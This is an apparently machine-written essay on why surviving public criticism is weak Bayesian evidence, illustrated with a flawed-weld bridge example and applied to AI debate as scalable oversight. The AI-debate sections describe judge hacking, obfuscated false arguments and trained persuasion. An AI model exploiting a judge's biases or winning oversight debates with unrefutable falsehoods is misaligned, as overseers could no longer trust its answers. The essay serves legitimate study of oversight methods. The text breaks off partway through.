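# Why Surviving Public Criticism Is Weak Evidence of Correctness, and What This Means for AI Debate as Oversight

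## The step from "unrefuted" to "correct", and how AI debate relies on it

People tend to treat a claim as probably right when critics have attacked it in public and none has refuted it. A claim survives criticism when its audience does not think any critic has refuted it, whether or not it contains a real flaw. Philosophers have defended versions of the inference from survival to probable correctness since at least the nineteenth century, and people who cannot check a technical argument themselves often have little else to go on. Since 2018, researchers have also tried to use this inference to supervise AI. In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and an answer wins when the opponent fails to defeat it. The judge is a person or a weaker model, usually less informed than the debaters.

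Suppose an engineer posts a long argument online that a new bridge design is safe. Five critics reply. The engineer responds to each of them, then announces that these responses refute every objection. A reader with no training in engineering reads the whole thread and has to decide how much it should make them trust the bridge.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that we may presume an opinion true when everyone has had the chance to contest it and nobody has refuted it. He thought no other procedure gives a fallible being any right to feel assured. But even when challengers have tried and failed, he wrote, we are "far enough from certainty still". Mill was defending the right to act on an opinion, which requires less than showing that it is probably true. He also reckoned that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident. The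 ratio is rhetorical, but taken literally it is a problem for the bridge, because if the five critics were drawn at random from such a public, there would be about a 95% chance that none of them was competent.

*The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the much bolder claim that the repeated failure of counter-arguments is far stronger evidence for an argument than anything in the argument itself. It reasons that your own failure to find a flaw shows only that you can't find one, while repeated failures show that many informed and motivated people have looked and found nothing. The post applies this to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, crediting 30% of its strength to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of its critics.

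This inference is partly sound, because if a successful criticism would have lowered your confidence, a failed one has to raise it, at least a little. But how much it rises depends on how likely the critics were to succeed if the claim was wrong, and the reader of the bridge thread has very little idea of that.

### Selection, verification and persuasion

Suppose the bridge design does have a flaw, a welded joint that will crack after ten years of heavy traffic. Finding it would take a fatigue specialist a couple of days with the drawings. Five people replied to the design. Two dislike the look of the bridge, one thinks it costs too much, one misread a table, and one asked about wind and got a correct answer. All five would have written the same things if the weld had been sound, so defeating their objections gives us no information about the weld. This is the selection problem, which arises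 because the critics are whoever chose to reply.

In *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, the blogger Andy Masley describes how people become more certain of unusual beliefs by arguing with weak critics. A new Marxist meets many people who object to Marxism but very few who know enough economics to explain what is wrong with the labour theory of value. Nearly every conversation ends with the critic looking ignorant or callous, and the Marxist grows more certain. Masley thinks this added certainty is the only mistake. Most people will be terrible critics of any unusual idea, good or bad, so beating them should not make you any more confident in it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay added that an idea may gain some credibility when critics who were in a position to expose its flaws fail to do so.

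That qualification is hard for readers to apply, because a thread does not show who never read the argument. The fatigue specialist may have read it, found nothing wrong and left no comment, or may never have opened it. A commenter on *The failure of counter-arguments argument* asked whether its author was assuming that effective criticisms, if they existed, would appear somewhere we could find them. The author said yes and called the assumption reasonable. The commenter replied that anyone who controls the discussion can let in only the bad criticisms.

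A larger number of critics doesn't establish that a claim is correct either. Another commenter on the same post argued that if a hundred experts all make the same flawed objection, the later ones add almost nothing. The author disagreed, since the repetition would suggest that the experts had no better objection. The commenter's answer seems right for bridges. Experts may all raise the first objection that occurs to them, feel no need to go further, and miss a problem that a surface inspection would never reveal.

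Suppose instead that one of the five is the fatigue specialist and raises the weld, and the engineer responds with three dense paragraphs on stress ranges. The reader now faces the verification problem, because judging the rebuttal takes the same knowledge they lacked when they turned to the comments. Fluency is a poor guide, since someone can easily be good at arguing and still be wrong. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander expects to be able to "argue circles around" the average uneducated person.

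The verification problem also undercuts the LessWrong post's best reason for relying on critics. Its author tells a commenter that "your own brainpower is overrated" and that a large group of experts will find more flaws than you will. That is probably true, but somebody still has to decide whether the experts' criticisms failed, and the author concedes that this was a personal judgement call. The last step therefore still depends on the individual brainpower that the author calls overrated.

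The engineer has every reason to announce that all objections have been answered, whether or not the weld is sound, and may sincerely believe it either way. The announcement therefore adds no technical evidence about the weld. It can still persuade a reader who was unsure about each rebuttal to accept that all of them succeeded, which is the persuasion problem. It may also affect selection, if a sixth critic sees it and concludes that the discussion is over. A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a related concern that once people treat repelled criticism as a mark of truth, someone will fake the signs of having repelled it.

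Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, a panel of the world's best bridge engineers would solve the problem of who the critics are, but it wouldn't help a layman follow the exchange.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Someone supervising a capable AI system can be in much the same position as the reader of the thread. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Its example is a group of people with no medical training who want sound medical advice from a language model. The model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician,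 along with a lot of dated and debunked material, and the group isn't allowed to ask a doctor which of the two it is getting.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes between oversight as a training method that makes honesty the model's best strategy and oversight as a check at the time of use that catches false statements. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model based on people's scores or rankings of its outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful.

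In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping a person judge an AI system by giving the system an opponent. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

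"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration about beaches and weather, and the hope is that strong opponents will pick the line that determines the answer. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go who cannot evaluate the moves can learn something by watching two professionals play one game to the end and counting the score.

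After training, the developers do not need to run debates. The system gives its opening answer, and users rely on it because answers with refutable flaws tended to lose during training.

The proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the premise that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To show why this might be so, they describe a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob claims it shows a dog, so he cannot admit to the eye and calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of that thin rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more claims about the picture, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the rules allow Alice to reveal. When the researchers played this game informally, they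 found lying extremely difficult.

A photograph suits debate because its parts constrain one another tightly and a judge can settle a dispute by looking at a single pixel. It is far from obvious that a safety argument for a bridge has the same structure, and the 2018 paper says that the truth of the premise in any particular setting is an empirical matter. It also raises the concern that judges may simply believe what they want to hear. A follow-up paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), argued that only experiments on people could resolve such uncertainties about human reasoning and bias. The 2018 paper also offers theoretical support for debate through an analogy from computational complexity, but a debater might still win with what *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly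 locate.

The premise combines two requirements. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* states that a debater has reason to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can both catch a lie and refute it convincingly. Michael and colleagues likewise tie the deterrent to refutations that succeed "in the eyes of the judge". A debater, like the engineer, is penalized for being visibly refuted rather than for saying something false.

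### Consultancy and hidden information

To test whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual one, called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so the judge can't infer anything from which answer the consultant defends. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which the expert is deliberately dishonest in half the sessions.

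Consultancy is also common outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in that situation. So is a bridge reader who writes to the engineer with questions and hears from nobody else. The forced wrong answers make the comparison somewhat unfair, however. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that requiring a consultant to defend an answer it would never endorse makes consultancy look artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer.

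Experimenters also need debaters who have an advantage over the judge, and in 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything one could debate. Irving and colleagues suggested using information asymmetry instead, giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see so that their extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. In Michael and colleagues' version, the debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and the judge had not. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story that the software verified as genuine. The judge had to answer a hard comprehension question using only the quotations and the debaters' arguments.

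This substitution affects how to interpret the results. A judge who cannot see the story may benefit from debate only because the two opponents find the relevant passages. Someone judging the bridge argument, however, has all the drawings but doesn't know how to read them. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see the full task and the proposed answer, and test whether a critic helps the judge check it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hide no text, and have a strong model debate before weaker models or people with no expertise in the subject. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

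### An appointed opponent

Public discussion and AI debate both accept arguments that opponents failed to defeat. They differ most in where the opponents come from. The critics in the bridge thread were whoever happened to come across it, whereas a debate assigns an opponent, shows it the argument and rewards it for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. One model plays both roles on mathematics problems, writing a solution as the generator and attacking it as the critic. A weaker model, which the researchers never update, votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. If six of the votes are that it is correct, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The equivalent for the bridge would be to hire a second engineer of the same ability whose fee rises with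 every juror who votes against the design.

Mill gave an older example of this. Even the Roman Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint. The Church assigns someone to argue against the candidate rather than relying on critics to come forward.

Appointing a critic greatly reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides ensures that they are matched, but it may also give them the same blind spots, so that the model overlooks the same weld as critic that it overlooked as designer.

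Repetition gives AI debate another advantage over the thread. The reader of the bridge argument sees only one exchange, whereas a model in training debates opponents many times. A judge who is sometimes wrong can therefore still teach the model honesty, provided that lies lose more often than true answers do. But if the judge errs in a consistent direction, repetition teaches the model to win by exploiting that bias instead of by being right, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking.

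Training may therefore actively encourage the kind of persuasion that amounted to one boastful sentence in the thread. Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but thought this was worse because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to reward, and the two systems could settle on a consistent pair of lies. When asked about manipulation after the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gave essentially the same answer, that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out.

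Much still depends on the judge, who has to recognise that the other debater is right. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between a judge who treats the critic's words as claims to verify and one who treats them as testimony to summarise. If the critic says a weld will crack at a certain load, the first kind of judge tries the calculation, while the second records that the critic disagrees and the designer has replied, which is about all the reader of the bridge thread could do.

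## How much surviving criticism should raise confidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, reduces the bridge reader's problem to two numbers. The chance of exposure, s, is the probability that criticism would visibly refute the claim if the claim were wrong. The false refutation rate, f, is the probability that criticism would appear to refute the claim if it were right. A wrong claim therefore survives with probability 1 − s and a right claim survives with probability 1 − f, which makes the likelihood ratio

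(1 − f) / (1 − s).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable survival is if the claim is right than if it is wrong. The reader multiplies this ratio by their prior odds, the odds they would have given the claim before seeing the thread. Someone who was at 50% had odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 3 would take them to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Since f cannot be less than zero, the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − s). If critics had a 50% chance of exposing a bad design, survival can at most double the odds that the design is good. If s and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from survival. If f is larger than s, survival should lower confidence. This could happen with an audience that ridicules strange truths and overlooks familiar mistakes.

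### Working out the chance of exposure

Criticism exposes the weak weld only if a competent critic studies the design, finds the flaw and publishes it, and the audience then recognises that the critic is right. The probability that all this happens, s, is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose a fatigue specialist has a 0.5 chance of studying the drawings and a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw if she does. Once she has found it, she has a 0.5 chance of posting about it, since she might email the engineer privately or say nothing. If there is then a 0.5 chance that readers still recognise she is right after the engineer replies, s is only 0.05, even though no single step is very unlikely.

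Let f be 0.02, because everyone occasionally accepts a bad objection. The ratio is then 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, so a reader who was 50% confident should become about 51% confident.

Improving only some of the steps helps less than one might hope. Suppose a specialist is certain to read the argument, find the flaw and publish her criticism, but readers have only a 0.5 chance of recognising that she is right. Then s is 0.5, and the argument's survival raises a reader's confidence in it to 66%.

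Now suppose the city pays a firm to check every weld and publish what it finds. Reading and publishing become nearly certain. If the firm has about a 0.9 chance of finding the flaw, and the city has about a 0.9 chance of understanding the report, s is roughly 0.8. The ratio is 0.98/0.2, or 4.9, so a clean report raises someone's confidence from 50% to about 83%.

### Twenty critics

Suppose twenty people criticise the design instead of one, each with s = 0.05 and f = 0.02. Suppose also that, given whether the design is sound, one critic's failure doesn't make another's any more or less likely. The ratios then multiply, and twenty factors of 1.0316 come to about 1.86, which raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 65%.

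That is still much less than the audit provides. The twenty critics together have a 64% chance of exposing a bad design, but they also have a 33% chance of appearing to refute a good one, because each extra critic might raise a bad objection that people accept.

If all twenty critics miss the same flaws, perhaps because they trained on the same textbook and it doesn't cover this kind of weld, the ratio stays at about 1.03. Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose the group can notice only a tenth of all possible flaws, and each critic has an even chance of exposing any one of those. Each critic alone still has s = 0.05. Twenty together will expose practically every flaw the group can notice, so s rises to 0.10, and adding more critics won't raise it further. If they also share their mistaken objections, so that f stays at 0.02, the reader's confidence ends up at 52%.

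Critics in a public thread also share an audience. If the readers can't follow an argument about stress ranges, twenty specialists with different training will all fail to persuade them for the same reason. So even very diverse critics are far from independent in the sense the calculation requires.

The table shows what each case is worth to readers with different priors.

| What the design survived | Ratio | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
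|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, or twenty who all miss the same things | 1.03 | 10.3% | 51% | 90.3% |
| Twenty independent critics | 1.86 | 17% | 65% | 94% |
| A commissioned audit | 4.9 | 35% | 83% | 98% |

After a clean audit, a reader who started out 10% confident that the design was safe still thinks it is probably unsafe. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a paper on the reliability of scientific findings, states the general rule that passing a test justifies accepting a hypothesis only if the test is strong enough relative to the hypothesis's prior probability.

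### What philosophers have required of a test

In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that our best-warranted beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He gives a belief the same credit whether nobody accepts the invitation or somebody accepts it and fails to refute the belief. Under the formula, these two cases are very different, because s is near zero when no competent critic accepts. Mill does ask more of an individual thinker, whose judgement deserves confidence only if he has looked for objections instead of avoiding them.

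Mill thought people could not feel so sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been allowed to question it. Sixty years later, Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun bends starlight during an eclipse, and the results favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) cites this as a prime example of a good test, because the two theories made sharply different predictions. Most of Newton's earlier successes had come in conditions where the theories' predictions were too close for the instruments of the time to tell apart. So his physics had survived two centuries of open criticism by extremely able people who had little chance of exposing this error.

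The philosopher Karl Popper thought we should ask of a hypothesis "what tests, what trials, it has withstood", rather than discuss how probable it is. He called a hypothesis corroborated when it had passed severe tests, but never gave a satisfactory account of what makes a test severe. According to Mayo (2006), the school that followed him stalled because it could not justify its basic principle, that data support a claim only when they come from serious attempts to refute it.

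In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets a more exact requirement, that data warrant a hypothesis only if it fits them and, with high probability, would have done less well on the test had it been false. She adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws isn't enough. The five critics in the thread may have tried their hardest, but none could assess a weld.

Mayo's second condition roughly requires s to be high. But she would not use s to update the odds that a claim is true, because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. If only one design in a hundred from this office is sound, passing the audit raises the probability that a design is sound from 1% to about 5%, so the design is well tested but still almost certainly unsafe. Anyone deciding whether to drive across the bridge needs that probability, and calculating it requires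 a prior.

Mayo also objects to relying on likelihood ratios alone, partly because the two hypotheses being compared may not be the only possibilities. She discusses an example from van Dongen and colleagues in which someone sees one white swan. This refutes "all swans are black", so the likelihood ratio for "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite. But the sighting does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% or 60% of swans are white.

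The same mistake is easy to make with the bridge. Suppose wind problems make up a tenth of the ways the design could be unsafe, and the thread would expose a wind problem nine times in ten and never expose any other kind. The claim is that the bridge is safe, so the reader has to compare "safe" with "unsafe for any reason". Then s is only 0.09, and the ratio is 1.08. A reader who instead compares "safe" with "unsafe in wind" gets a ratio of 9.8.

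Her other objection is that the ratio may leave out how someone obtained the data. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) gives the example of pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Good readings would be poor evidence that any gas leak was within safe limits if the workers had kept lowering the pressure until the test passed. Similarly, an engineer could reword a safety argument after every objection until the objections stopped. The ratio can account for this only if the reader counts the rewording as part of the evidence and asks how often the argument for an unsafe design would also have reached a version that nobody objects to. It also matters whether the engineer responds to a complaint about a bridge's weld by replacing the weld, which makes the bridge safer, or by rewriting the paragraph about it, which only makes the complaint harder to state.

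van Dongen and colleagues think that severity can be given a place in Bayesian statistics, and that Mayo neglects how specific a claim is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl about two forecasts for next month's weather in Turin. One forecast is for rain on three days, and the other is for rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of thirty, and only one of them makes the second forecast correct, so its success would be much more impressive. Claims in public arguments often resemble the vaguer forecast. "The bridge is fundamentally sound" will survive nearly anything, because no critic could show that it was false. "No weld will crack within fifty years at this traffic load" gives a fatigue specialist something to attack.

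### When "nobody has refuted it" is a good argument

Logic textbooks call the inference from "nobody has disproved it" to "it is true" the argument from ignorance, and usually class it as a fallacy. But Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argue that such arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, had already compared the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second seems much better, although both rest on a failure to find something.

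Their explanation uses the same mathematics as the bridge. A drug test has a sensitivity, the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and a selectivity, the probability that it shows none if the drug is safe. If we replace "toxic" with "flawed", sensitivity is s and selectivity is 1 − f. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to our low prior belief in ghosts and to how poorly our tests detect them. Tuzet (2015) warns against a related confusion in legal argument, between a lack of evidence about a claim and a negative test result.

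This also addresses the common complaint that people who say "then show me the flaw" are shifting the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that calling this "shifting the burden of proof" only labels the argument as weak without explaining why. The engineer's challenge is a poor reason to trust the bridge if nobody able to find a flaw has looked, but quite a good one just after a thorough audit has found none.

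Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to show how strong silence can be as evidence. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming and hear that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this means very little. If everybody has replied, Smith must have said yes. They call the completeness of the record its degree of epistemic closure. When no fatigue specialist has objected in a thread, the strength of that evidence also depends on how complete the record is, which the reader usually can't tell.

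People seem to take some of this into account. In one of their experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated arguments from 0 to 10. Reliable sources raised the average rating from 3.21 to 5.58, while positive claims averaged only slightly higher than negative ones, at 4.53 against 4.27. In another experiment, with 72 students, the strength of arguments from silence depended heavily on which record was silent. Participants gave a fairly high rating, 6.16, to the argument that a book should be on the shelf because the library catalogue did not list it as missing, though arguments of this form averaged 3.36. But the experimenters told participants what the source was, while the reader of the thread has to guess, which is much harder.

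### Armstrong's argument and the replies to it

Stuart Armstrong's *The failure of counter-arguments argument* defends its position with a principle called conservation of expected evidence. Under this principle, your confidence before seeing some evidence must equal the average of the confidence you would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely you think that result is.

He is right that failed criticism should raise confidence, at least when s is greater than f. But the same principle shows that the rise can be tiny if the critics were almost certain to fail whether or not the design is correct. With s = 0.05 and f = 0.02, a reader at 50% should expect the design to survive with probability 96.5%. A visible refutation would cut their confidence to 29%, a fall of 21 points. Their expected confidence after the debate must still be 50%, and because survival is so much more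 likely than refutation, a rise of less than one point is enough to balance that fall.

Armstrong believes the effect is large, crediting the failure of critics with 70% of the case for AI risk. It isn't obvious what he means by this figure, but one natural reading is a share on a logarithmic scale. If the whole case multiplies your odds by ten, the critics' failure then multiplies them by about five. With f = 0.02, that requires s to be about 0.8, so Armstrong's critics would have to be as reliable as the commissioned audit. This is hard to reconcile with his own remark that the most prominent people in AI had not yet made a really good attempt to refute the argument.

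Several replies to his post also address how much confidence should rise. One commenter pointed out that he could generate millions of incoherent critiques of creationism by computer, and their failure would not affect his confidence at all. In that case s equals f, and a million ratios of exactly 1 still multiply to 1. Another observed that, as in the wind problem, a counter-argument covers only some of the ways a claim could be wrong, so defeating it can't raise confidence by more than the probability assigned to those ways.

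A third commenter asked about creationists, who also believe that their critics have failed. Armstrong answered that we should ignore them because their failures of reasoning are well established. But the commenter was worried about everyone else who holds a belief strongly, and I think Armstrong is too lenient with them. Part of s is the chance that the audience would recognise a refutation, and for a committed believer that chance may be close to zero. The same exchange can therefore be decent evidence for an open-minded reader but worthless to a committed believer.

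One reply argued that if experts' failure to refute an argument counts in its favor, their remaining unconvinced should count against it. Armstrong agreed, but called this a small worry in the case of AI risk because he had reasons to doubt that the experts were being rational. In the bridge example, it could easily outweigh the evidence from survival. Suppose a good safety argument would convince a given engineer 30% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. An engineer who reads the argument and stays unconvinced then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Combining that with the 1.03 for survival, and treating the two as independent, lowers the reader's confidence in the design from 50% to about 45%, even though the design survived criticism.

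Armstrong's disagreement with the commenter about a hundred experts who all make the same flawed objection is easier to settle with the idea of closure, the assumption that a source would have mentioned anything stronger if it existed. A study Hahn co-wrote looks at people being "damned by faint praise", where weak positive information makes an audience think worse of someone. A reference that praises a candidate only for punctuality has this effect if we expect the referee to have mentioned anything better. Weak criticism can likewise count in a claim's favour, as Armstrong says, but only if the experts would have given a stronger objection had they had one. It is very reassuring if an auditor who has spent two months on the drawings complains only about the paint, but not if a hundred passers-by do, because they probably didn't examine anything else.

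### Who is left in the argument

So far we have assumed a fixed chance that a competent critic looks at an argument. In practice, the argument affects who stays to discuss it.

The LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and each person judges the strength of that round with some random error. Those who find it unconvincing leave, and the rest hear the next round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, simply because the others have left. Trammell adds that most people picked at random would not be persuaded if they were made to hear every round.

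Surviving criticism is even weaker evidence when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and each reader has an 80% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 readers, about 107 accept all ten. The other 893 stop at different steps, and around four in five readers would accept whichever step a given sceptic rejected. Believers can then say, accurately, that nearly everyone who finished the argument agrees with it, and that each sceptic's objection looks wrong to most people who have considered it. Both statements can be accurate even if the claim is false. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole chain has only a 35% chance of being right.

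This kind of filtering reduces s in two ways. Someone who could have found a mistake in step eight may have left at step three, and those who remain are the least likely to recognise the mistake if an outsider points it out. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that it matters much whether people leave after a single bad argument or sample all the arguments and gradually get fed up.

Another commenter, Raemon, described reading critics of the case for AI risk over about four years and becoming more confident in the case because the critics didn't seem to understand or address its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor engagement from critics is some evidence for an argument, but thought the selection effect was so strong and hard to remove that the evidence must be very limited. This seems right to me as a general rule, though Raemon was reading the best-known critics, which is much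 better than relying on whichever critics happen to respond.

Belief systems may benefit from driving critics away. Noosphere89 quotes a forum user called 1a3orn, who compares this to advance-fee scams, where an absurd opening story gets rid of people who would see through the later stages. If a movement has an abrasive leader, or if newcomers first meet one of its silly beliefs, fewer outsiders read the rest, and its members can then boast that nobody has refuted it. 1a3orn thinks that groups can develop this way without anyone intending it. In the bridge example, if the engineer is so rude that the chance of a fatigue specialist reading the argument falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio drops from 1.03 to about 1.005, even though fewer objections appear in the thread.

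Masley's complaint about weak critics doesn't depend on anyone leaving, since most people argue badly against any unusual idea from the start. He recalls deciding at 17 that conservatives were stupid because one asked how America would fight terrorists after signing a nuclear arms agreement with Russia. He now counts that exchange as zero evidence about nuclear policy. The evidence is exactly zero only if s and f are equal, but for a conversation like that one the difference is too small to matter.

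His remedy is to engage only with people who know the basic facts and aren't there to defend their side, and to look for the best criticism available. This should raise s, but it lets the believer decide which critics count. A commenter on his post warned that people can ignore disagreement by labelling it bad criticism.

An advocate who chooses which objections the audience sees can make survival worthless as evidence. Suppose the engineer receives twenty objections and publishes a page with ten of them, each with a convincing answer. The engineer could have answered all twenty if the design were sound and nineteen if it had a bad weld, which is still more than enough to fill the page. The page looks the same either way, so the ratio is 1, even if every answer on it is correct. Mill insisted for a similar reason that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will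 defend them as well as they can, not only from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and alongside refutations.

### When survival is strong evidence

A reader of any such thread can usefully ask, "If this were wrong, how would I have found out by now?" There is no good answer in the case of the five critics, but there is one for the audit, because the firm had the drawings, the skills, a reason to check every weld and a duty to publish the result.

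A sixth comment under the bridge argument might read, "I do fatigue analysis for a living, I checked the welds and found nothing." A reader who believes her knows that a competent critic looked and would have reported any flaw she found. Even if she had only a 0.4 chance of finding an existing flaw, with f still at 0.02, her comment gives a ratio of 1.63 and raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 62%. That one comment is much stronger evidence than the engineer's defeat of all five original objections.

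Survival is even stronger evidence when recognising a refutation takes no expertise. If the engineer announces in advance that the bridge will carry a convoy of forty loaded lorries without sagging more than five centimetres, anybody can read the gauge afterwards. But that test would reveal little about a weld that takes ten years to crack, so the test has to suit the suspected flaw.

A second audit of the weld would help if it were independent of the first and equally good. The two likelihood ratios of 4.9 would multiply to 24, so two clean reports would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 96%. But if the second firm uses the same software and inspection manual, it may miss whatever the first one missed, in which case confidence should stay at 83%, where the first report left it.

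## What the record of criticism shows in science, cryptography and software

The bridge example used invented probabilities. Researchers have measured some real ones in scientific publishing, where critics mostly work unpaid and get little credit, and in cryptography, where breaking someone else's design is a publishable result. Flawed claims can last for years in both fields, but for different reasons.

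### Which papers attract a critic

In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 critical letters, which are short papers that a journal publishes to criticise another paper. The letters date from 1990 onwards and come from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and the *Physical Review* family of physics journals. The team chose them as a best case because editors or referees vet them and the journals are famous, so if formal criticism has any effect, it should show up here. In a sample the team read from the three general journals, most letters were real criticism, though the share in PNAS was only 65%.

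They then ranked each criticised paper by its citations over three years against the other papers in its journal. If critics picked their targets at random, the average rank would be the 50th percentile. It was the 68th in PNAS and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*. Papers that drew on several disciplines or had unusual references also received more letters, but much of that difference disappeared when they were compared with equally cited papers.

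Chen and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that flaws are spread fairly evenly across papers, and that a flaw is more likely to be noticed when more people read the paper. If so, a lack of criticism is some evidence that a widely read paper is correct, but almost no evidence that an obscure one is. They can't rule out that editors prefer to print criticism of famous papers, because they have no data on the letters that editors rejected. But the pattern holds across journals with different editors, which counts somewhat against that possibility.

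Letters are rare even in the best case. The team found 517 PNAS papers criticised in letters over thirteen years, about forty a year, in a journal that publishes thousands annually. Unless serious flaws are about as rare, most flawed papers never receive a letter, and a reader learns very little from the absence of one.

### How many flaws reviewers find

It is harder to measure how often critics who do read a paper find its flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws a real paper contains. Godlee and colleagues (1998) got around this by adding eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sending it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of them. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number.

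Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors. The researchers then gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught package. The averages on the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and training made only a slight difference.

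A reviewer had roughly a 29% chance of reporting any given major error in the first paper. If reviewers were independent, at least one of two would catch it 49% of the time, and at least one of three would catch it 64% of the time. Real panels probably do worse, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

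These counts may make reviewers look worse than they are. One man wrote to *Times Higher Education* about a BMJ test he had unknowingly taken part in, which used a paper with eight planted errors. He had told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to write more if they wanted it. He scored at most three out of eight, but his report would have been enough to stop the paper. Review may therefore be quite likely to stop a paper with many errors. This reasoning doesn't apply to a paper with a single serious flaw, which gives each reviewer only one thing to find.

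Planted errors might be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in how the trials were reported. That is slightly below the rates for planted errors, so the use of planted errors doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

### Getting a criticism published and noticed

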